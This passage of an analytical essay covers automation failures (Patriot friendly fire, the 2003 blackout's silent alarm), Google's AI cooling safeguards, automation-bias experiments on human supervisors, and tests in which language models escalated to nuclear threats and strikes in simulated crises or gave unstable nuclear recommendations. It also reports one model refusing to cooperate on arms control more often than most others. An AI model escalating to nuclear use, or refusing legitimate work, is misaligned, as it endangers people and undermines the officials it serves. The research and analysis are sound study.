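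More recently, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected, which would mean that a pilot made the mistake rather than an automatic battery. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft human crews would have shot down in 2003 without Patriot's software, so we cannot conclude from the 18 per cent figure that automation made things worse.

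After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistake, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles within Patriot's reach.

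### The alarm that did not sound

Four months later, on 14 August 2003, a computer failure with the opposite effect helped to black out a large part of North America. About 50 million people lost power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The trouble began in Ohio, where operators at the company FirstEnergy relied on software to tell them when a line had disconnected. Most of the computer times below come from a timeline by Dagle.

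| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | The alarm program fails, and the operators do not notice |
| 2:41 p.m. | The main server fails and a backup takes over |
| 2:54 p.m. | The backup fails too |
| 3:05 p.m. | The first of three high-voltage lines disconnects after touching a tree |
| 3:08 p.m. | Staff restart the server, but nobody tests the alarms, which still do not work |
| 3:41 p.m. | The third line disconnects, and the control-room lights flicker |
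| 4:05 p.m. | Another major line disconnects, and the failure begins to spread out of control |

The operators took the silent alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Other companies telephoned to report problems, but the operators' own screens did not show them. ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid* reports that they began to understand the situation when the lights flickered, too late to stabilise the grid. With working alarms, they would have had about an hour to act after losing the first line. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Operators are unlikely to cut off customers deliberately if they think the grid is healthy.

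The safeguards also failed. The backup server took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else, so it had the same fault as the server it replaced. MISO, the regional grid organisation in Indiana, had its own software that should have revealed the danger. An analyst had switched off the program's automatic runs to fix a problem and then forgotten to switch them back on, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004).

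The bug was in about four million lines of GE's code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). It appeared only when two parts of the program tried to change the same data at almost the same moment. FirstEnergy's spokesman, quoted in Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*, said it had never appeared before the day of the blackout and took weeks to find. GE said customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the bug.

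If a system runs for three million hours without a failure, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about one per million hours. At that rate, one control room would have a failure about once in 114 years. Few AI products could offer such a record, but it didn't protect FirstEnergy, where a single silent failure did harm because it came on an afternoon when other things were going wrong.

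The software was only part of the cause. The task force mostly blamed FirstEnergy for poor communication, inadequate training and letting trees grow too close to its lines. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) goes further and does not count the alarm program's failure as a cause, because people and organisations could have prevented its consequences. That is a fair judgement of responsibility, but the failure also had a simple technical remedy. The alarm program could have sent a signal every minute to show that it was working, and a separate device could have warned operators if the signal stopped. NORAD's constant test messages served a similar purpose, although their design caused a false alarm in 1980.

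Automatic relays then helped to spread the blackout. At 4:05 p.m., a relay treated heavy current and low voltage on a line as a short circuit and disconnected it. This pushed more power onto other lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn. The relays worked as set, and they prevented equipment damage that could have kept the power off for much longer. But each relay responded only to conditions at its own end of a line, without accounting for how disconnecting the line would affect the rest of the grid.

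### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's data centres need pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove the heat from their computers. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that a machine-learning program had cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent in tests at a working data centre. The program recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018 Google announced that it had given the program direct control of cooling at several sites because the operators had found this arrangement laborious.

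The program works in a five-minute cycle:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program chooses the combination that should use the least energy without breaking the safety limits.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the instructions and carries them out.

Google described several safeguards around this cycle.

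| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Action limits | Engineers restrict the program to a narrow range of settings and accept smaller savings in return |
| Confidence check | The program estimates how uncertain it is about each action and discards doubtful ones |
| Two-stage check | The program compares each action with a list of limits written by operators, and the local control system checks it again |
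| Operator override | Operators can take back control at any time |
| Fallback rules | If the connection fails or the program breaks a limit, the ordinary rule-based controller takes over |

The two-stage check would stop an extreme setting, but a false temperature reading might cause errors in both stages. The action limits are therefore especially useful, because they restrict the damage even if nobody notices the false reading.

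Google said that direct control saved 12 per cent of cooling energy at first and about 30 per cent after some nine months, as the program gathered more data. The higher saving reported in 2016, when the program only gave advice, may reflect different sites or baselines rather than better performance. All these percentages apply only to cooling energy. If cooling used 10 per cent of a data centre's electricity, a 30 per cent saving would reduce the total by 3 per cent.

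Google measured these results itself and does not appear to have published an independent audit. Later work supports the general idea but suggests smaller gains elsewhere. In 2018 another Google team, led by Nevena Lazic, reported that a simpler learned model could safely control temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of trying out different settings, and did so more efficiently than the existing controllers. In 2022 DeepMind and its partners, including the equipment maker Trane, reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from live experiments at two commercial sites. All these results come from organisations with an interest in the technology, although the experiments are stronger evidence than a single before-and-after figure.

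Data-centre cooling is unusually well suited to a learned controller. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, or about 105,000 a year, and sensors soon show whether each one had the predicted effect. Patriot crews fired in only 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A bad cooling decision also usually just wastes some electricity. If cooling fails completely, operators can still switch off computers, as Google did in London during the heatwave of July 2022, when several cooling systems failed at once. Customers lost service for hours, but the shutdown protected the machines. Google attributed the failure to its cooling equipment and the extreme heat, not to AI.

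### AI on the grid and in nuclear plants

Most of the newer AI tools that companies have described in power grids and nuclear plants have less authority than Google's cooling program. GridOptions helps operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT plan the next day's switching actions. Britain's grid operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar power from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. Operators can soon check each forecast against actual generation, and reserve power stations can cover ordinary errors.

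In April 2025, PJM and Google announced that they would use AI to help process the queue of power stations waiting to connect to PJM's grid. This might save months of paperwork, but the announcement is not evidence that it has, and the AI does not control any equipment.

In late 2024, PG&E began installing a generative AI tool made by Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The tool searches the plant's technical documents and has no control over the reactor. A PG&E executive estimated in 2025 that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching through records. The tool could save at most that much time, and the estimate doesn't show how much it has saved. A useful trial would measure the time saved and count how often the tool missed a document, because an engineer who relied on an incomplete search could plan maintenance badly.

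| Use | Authority | Public evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Acts under supervision | The company's own measurements |
| GridOptions | Advises | Use by operators; better evidence would be lower congestion costs |
| British solar forecasts | Advises | Forecast errors that anyone with the generation data can check |
| PJM's connection queue | Processes applications | An announced project |
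| Diablo Canyon's document search | Finds information | An estimate of the time spent searching |

Automatic reactor shutdown has a much longer record than any of these tools, but it acts on fixed limits and has a safe state to move the reactor into. That record is therefore weak evidence for putting a learned model in control of a reactor.

### Conditions for success

Google's cooling program had frequent feedback, bounded actions, a safe fallback and cheap errors. The other cases lacked at least one of these.

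| Condition | Google's cooling | Patriot in 2003 | FirstEnergy's alarms | Assessing a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Every five minutes | Few real engagements | Yes, until the alarms failed silently | None from real attacks |
| Bounded actions | Narrow range of settings | Broad criteria for what counted as a missile | The software only informed operators | The software only informs, but its warning could lead to a launch |
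| Safe fallback | Ordinary controller | Holding fire, at the risk of a missile getting through | Manual checks, if operators knew they needed them | Other sensors, and waiting if the forces can survive |
| Cheap errors | Usually | No | Not while lines were failing | No |

This pattern is plausible, but it comes from very few cases, which are not a representative sample. Investigators write long reports about crashes and blackouts but not about normal operation, and companies publicise their savings more readily than the trials they abandoned. Neither kind of report gives a general failure rate. Patriot and FirstEnergy also used conventional software, so their failures are better evidence of how people and organisations work with automation than of how often a trained model would be wrong.

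As with Lin's six conditions, some possible uses of AI in nuclear command meet these four and others do not. Software that predicts which missile parts need replacing can meet all four if technicians inspect the parts and keep their existing maintenance schedule. Judging whether a launch is the start of a war does not, because feedback is infrequent and errors can have grave consequences.

Governments would also have to prepare the fallback long before a crisis. Google can return to its ordinary controller because the company kept it running. A warning centre would likewise have to maintain its older software and keep its officers practised in using it.

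## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Governments that promise to keep a human in the loop assume that the person will usually notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, mostly by giving people a computer aid that sometimes makes mistakes and counting how many they catch.

### A simulator with an unreliable assistant

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known of these experiments, which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) says the subjects were 80 student volunteers. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

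Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times over eight short flights. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

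| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 occasions | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Psychologists call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

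Over all 100 occasions, the students with the aid did better than those without it. According to the 1999 paper's abstract, the students without the aid outperformed the others, but this is true only of the occasions when the aid failed. Aviation Today thought this gap should cause alarm about cockpit design. For each student, the aid prevented about 11 ordinary mistakes and caused about 6 new ones. If all the mistakes were equally serious, the aid was worth having. If the new ones were more than about 1.8 times as serious as the ordinary ones, the students would have been better off without it. In missile warning, the events that software gets wrong may well be the unusual ones that matter most.

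The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Operators may therefore follow a system even if they say it is unreliable.

### Why a better machine may get less checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and attributed the errors mainly to attention. People monitor a machine badly when manual tasks compete for their attention. The review found this in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

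Paying less attention to a machine that nearly always works is often sensible. Suppose a program is wrong once in 10,000 recommendations and each takes three minutes to check. An officer would spend 500 hours checking for every error found. At 20 recommendations a day, the officer would meet an error about once in 500 days. Skipping the checks would do no harm on the other days, so the officer would come to see checking as a waste of time.

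People are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool, as an airport screener searches a bag. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

Workload can make full checking impossible even for a conscientious person. If each recommendation takes three minutes to check, a person can check 20 in an hour, so if 40 arrive in that time, half go unchecked. Military software is moving in this direction. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an American Army unit in which 20 people using the Maven targeting system matched the performance of a cell of over 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If the 20 had to review as much material as the 2,000 did, each would have a hundred times as much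 to check.

Kahn and colleagues also quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate machine can therefore weaken the human check on it, sometimes so much that more errors get through. Suppose the old program is wrong 1 time in 100 and its supervisor catches 99 per cent of the errors. Then 1 recommendation in 10,000 is wrong and gets through. If the new program is wrong only 1 time in 1,000, but the supervisor relaxes and catches 80 per cent of the errors, 1 in 5,000 gets through. The machine's error rate has fallen tenfold, but the share of errors the supervisor misses has grown twentyfold, from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. More errors get through whenever the supervisor's share of misses grows by a larger factor than the machine's error rate shrinks.

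### Two checks on one screen

A supervisor who pays full attention can still miss errors if the machine supplies all the evidence. Suppose a program wrongly confirms 100 false alarms over many years. A reviewer who has separate radar data and has not seen the program's answer catches 90 of these errors and misses 10.

Now suppose the reviewer works from the program's own display. Of the 100 errors, 80 began with bad data that also appears on the display, and the reviewer catches only 10 per cent of them. The other 20 are cases where the program misread good data, and the reviewer still catches 90 per cent of those. The total caught is

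80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 26,

so 74 errors get through, more than seven times as many as before. The reviewer is just as skilled and careful as in the first case. A second reviewer at the same display would add little, because the same bad data would probably mislead both, much as a shared fault disables two backup programs.

These figures are invented, but they suggest asking whether the person supervising a machine can detect its errors whenever someone promises human control. A government can truthfully say that an officer reviews every warning even if the officer has no way to discover most of the errors. Patriot crews in 2003 were in roughly this position.

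### Knowledge of AI

The student pilots were using a simple alerting program, whereas Horowitz and Kahn tested advice that they described as coming from AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024). They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

The respondents had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some respondents read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and others that testing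 was still going on.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using quiz questions, experience and general familiarity. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Officers might therefore rely on AI more after a short introduction to it and less after thorough training.

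This is a reasonable worry, but the study supports it only weakly. The survey compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone. Very few respondents knew much about AI (only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly), so the curve is uncertain at the high-knowledge end. Changing an answer also may not be a mistake. Respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser.

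In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, they estimated that the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent.

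The difference is encouraging, but its cause is hard to identify. Cadets take courses on AI and military decisions, but the study did not assign anyone to take them. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and adjusting for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets answered three years later.

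Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This seems to result mostly from how they counted. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so the figure would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes everyone who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

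Across human and AI advisers, the cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been "extensively" tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when told testing was unfinished (4.6 per cent). In the experiment, the adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good judgement, which it would be if the description were accurate. A manufacturer's assurances could influence a real officer in the same way, whether or not they were justified.

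None of these experiments put the subjects in charge of real equipment. A wrong answer had no consequences for the students and cadets, and the machines failed far more often than anyone would tolerate in a warning centre. Real danger should make people more careful and rarer failures should make them less careful, but the experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. The aircraft surveys also tested only wrong advice, and not the failure to give a warning, which misled FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

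There is some evidence from professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers presented airline-style automation failures to pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, who made both omission and commission errors. Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An investigator who asks an officer what the screens showed may therefore get a sincere but false answer. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong computer advice made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

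### What reduces over-reliance

Skitka tested several remedies in a second simulator experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The table also covers her test of stated reliability and the experiment with pilots.

| Remedy | Subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | 48 students alone, 48 pairs | No effect on either kind of error |
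| The word "verify" beside each instruction | The same students | No effect |
| Training that they must check every instruction | The same students | No clear effect |
| Training about automation bias | The same students | 2.59 wrong instructions followed instead of 3.84; no effect on missed events |
| Stating how reliable each source is | 70 students in imagined scenarios | No general preference for the computer |
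| Telling people they are accountable | Pilots | No significant effect |

Training about the bias helped, but the trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. This result is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate". The finding about pairs casts doubt on any safeguard that relies on a second officer watching the same display, though the second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve.

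In the test of stated reliability, students imagined an aircraft with one failing engine. The computer indicated that it was the first engine, and the gauges indicated the second. Skitka told the students how often each source was right, and they generally believed the more reliable one. They weighed the evidence sensibly when it was put in front of them, so she concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they fail to look at other evidence. But these students had no other tasks, and the percentages were correct by definition. A displayed probability helps only if it is accurate, and the computer that misidentified the Moon as an attack in 1960 reportedly gave a certainty of 99.9 per cent.

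Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues could not produce this improvement by imposing accountability. Conscientious pilots may have been more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. This bears on the argument that officers will check carefully because they must answer for the outcome.

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard reported that this and similar interruptions reduced over-reliance, compared with explaining the AI's advice. The most effective designs were the least popular, so a busy organisation might soon switch them off. The aircraft surveys required a first answer in every round, which may have kept reliance lower than it would be with an ordinary display. A first answer works as a check only if the person has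 enough information to give one.

Operators can also take back control now and then, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats as a well-established way to prevent complacency. A grid company could have operators plan the switching themselves one day a week. Taking back control would be harder with software that handles more data than people can.

Planting errors is a direct way to deal with the rarity of real ones. Airport screening software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. This gives screeners more to find and lets managers measure how often they miss something. If a grid company planted 200 bad switching plans over a year and its operators rejected 150, it could estimate that they catch 75 per cent of such errors, give or take 6 points. A developer could then use that rate instead of assuming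 that a human in the loop will notice.

Planting false attacks in a live missile-warning system would be reckless, because simulated data on a live display caused the false alarm of November 1979. Officers could face false attacks in a separate simulator, but they would know they were in one. The company planting bad switching plans can use its live system if a separate program blocks any bad plan that an operator approves.

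### Whether an automatic threat is more frightening

Supporters of an American dead hand want automation partly for its effect on the enemy. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable if a machine will carry it out. The theory comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

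British respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read a more explicit threat from Vladimir Putin to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version people kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that it was switched on.

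| Effect of automation, compared with the explicit human threat | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant change | 0.18 lower on a 7-point scale |
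| Estimated chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The first group read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording for the other two groups, which made the test harder. The members of Parliament (MPs) put the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent whether or not the launch was automatic. They were slightly less willing to defy the automatic threat, perhaps because they were less sure how a machine would behave. But Schwartz and Horowitz tested only for an effect in the expected direction, and the 0.18-point difference would probably have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

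Much of the effect came from making the threat explicit, which can be done without AI. In the first study, 35 per cent of the public thought a launch was likely if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56 per cent thought so if it defied the explicit threats.

The greater fear of accidents also complicates the result. A threat gives an enemy a reason to back down only if backing down makes the enemy safer. In the first study, automation raised the estimated chance of a launch if NATO defied Russia by about 12 points, but it raised the estimated chance of a mistaken launch even if NATO complied by about 13. On those figures, automation did not increase the safety NATO gained by complying. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might still encourage people to back down, and the first group became more reluctant to defy Russia. A frightened government might instead decide to destroy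 the system before it malfunctioned, an option the experiment did not offer.

These results give little support to the argument that America needs a dead hand. The imagined threat was to start a nuclear war to protect an invasion. Such a threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal, so automation could add more credibility to it than to a threat of retaliation for a nuclear attack, which most enemies would already expect. The experiments are better evidence that an aggressor might be tempted to automate, although the MPs' answers suggest that the benefit would be small.

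The respondents also knew from the scenario that the system was on. A real government would have to persuade its enemy of this without letting anyone inspect the software. It could also claim to have such a system without building one. If the enemy believed the claim, the government would get the same effect without the risk of an automatic launch.

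## Tests of current AI models

The more often an AI system gives bad advice, the more errors its human supervisor has to catch. Researchers can't observe a language model advising a real president in a nuclear crisis, so they put models in simulated crises and record their choices. Other tests measure how reliably models complete ordinary tasks, mostly in programming. Nearly all of this evidence concerns language models, which might draft assessments and options, rather than classifiers that sort radar tracks.

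### Nuclear crises between two models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early simulation in which five language models each played the leaders of eight imaginary countries. The scenarios began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models were prone to escalate suddenly, occasionally to nuclear weapons, and none became less aggressive as the simulation went on.

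In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a simulation in which GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google played the leaders of two invented nuclear states in 21 games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that the games lasted 329 turns in total and that the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

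The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation and how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and worked out who had gained ground.

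The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The others ranged from a diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained ground, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

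Payne also added accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear action, even a threat, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

Each model played 14 sides in total, counting a game against itself twice.

| Highest level reached, out of 14 sides | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
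|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Limited nuclear strike or above | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat against major cities or above | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2, both by accident |

No model ever chose a concession. Opponents reduced their level of force after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when there was a deadline. In the open-ended games, it usually went no further than threats, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike every time and won six of its eight games. A test without a deadline would have made it look safe. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories, such as a plot to overthrow the government, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

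### What the 95 per cent counts

In Payne's study, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 20 of 21 games, or 95 per cent. At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 20 of the 21 games as well. King's College London uses the first result in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports the second as 20 matches out of 21. AI Frontiers says that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which is wrong because the figure is the share of games, not of decisions.

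A game counts towards the second result if either side reached that level even once. Counting sides instead of games gives 32 out of 42, or 76 per cent. Counting actions gives a much lower figure. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, tactical strikes and anything above them made up at most 11 per cent of even the most aggressive model's actions.

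These figures are compatible because a game contains many actions. The average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides took about 31 actions between them. If each action had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96 per cent.

The second result may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne placed threats against cities above limited strikes on his ladder, so a side that made such a threat without firing anything would still be counted as using them. The totals include the results of accidents too.

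*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects mainly to the games' simulated accidents, all 46 of which made the chosen action more aggressive. Real accidents can also have the opposite effect, for example when a radio fails and an order does not get through. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. The model was already acting aggressively before these accidents, having chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. In the third game, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war after reading that the side that struck first would probably survive.

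### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. The rest covered arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them.

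In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a real nuclear-armed state and had to choose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Changing the country and adding certain sentences turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of 380,560 answers.

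The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation answers. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate and GLM, also Chinese, had the highest. Nearly all of these nuclear answers were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

The models often changed their answers when they received the same prompt again.

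| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Five matching answers are a demanding test, so the 43 per cent is not as bad as it sounds. A model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give that answer all five times on only about 44 per cent of prompts. The last column is more worrying, because on about a quarter of the prompts, chance would have determined whether an officer who asked once received a recommendation to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

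Staff could ask a model the same question five times and treat disagreement as a warning that it has no stable answer. This takes little effort and would probably be useful. Developers can also reduce the randomness in a model's answers, but this could make the problem harder to see, because the model might then repeat one answer every time even when another was nearly as likely. Agreement also does not show that the advice is good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

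Changing only the country in the scenario made a large difference. Averaged over all the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This may partly reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some models mentioned China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But it may also reflect how English-language writing portrays these countries. The benchmark cannot separate these two explanations, so if an analyst asked a model what North Korea would do next, the answer could be a good forecast or a stereotype.

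Jensen and colleagues tested framing by adding two sentences to the prompt, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and one suggesting a nuclear strike on strategic targets. These raised the nuclear rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. When the second sentence suggested a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek changed significantly, by 5.4 points. Framing had a smaller effect than the choice of country, but it is easier to overlook because an aide could write such sentences into a prompt without meaning to influence the answer.

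Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A government therefore cannot assume that a model that shows restraint in tests on crises will behave similarly in treaty negotiations.

The benchmark has no correct answers, because experts disagree about what a state should do in many of these situations, and in some a nuclear threat might be the best available choice. The rates therefore show how the models differ but not which one gives the best advice.

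The fixed options also limit the results. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. The alternatives they proposed were mostly combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one of the 40 included anything nuclear. For 28 of these, at least one of two reviewers thought the closest fixed option was the one the model had usually chosen before. The missing options probably did not distort the escalation results much, but they mattered more on arms control, where every alternative proposed conditional cooperation.

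### Games, rewards and real advice

The most obvious objection to the games is that they reward escalation. In Payne's simulation, a model that backed down lost ground. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) rewards escalation more strongly, because only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them always wins. The test compares languages, and some models recommended a strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This is useful evidence that wording and language affect what models recommend, but a high launch rate would show little more than a model's ability to apply the game's rules.

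In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in all eight of its games with deadlines, but in the benchmark it chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Unlike the games, the benchmark has no score, no opponent and no earlier turns to build on. It is therefore hard to describe a model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons without saying what the model was asked to do.

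The games are still relevant despite this objection, because a military planning tool would also have a goal, such as holding territory, and officers might well give it a deadline. The people who write a model's instructions need to know whether it becomes much more aggressive when told that defeat is close.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that such games are evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private, so a model learns mainly from the public statements. This explanation is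 plausible, but Panda and Reddie do not test it. If they are right, the model may also take an enemy's threats too seriously, which would be a dangerous mistake in an intelligence assessment.

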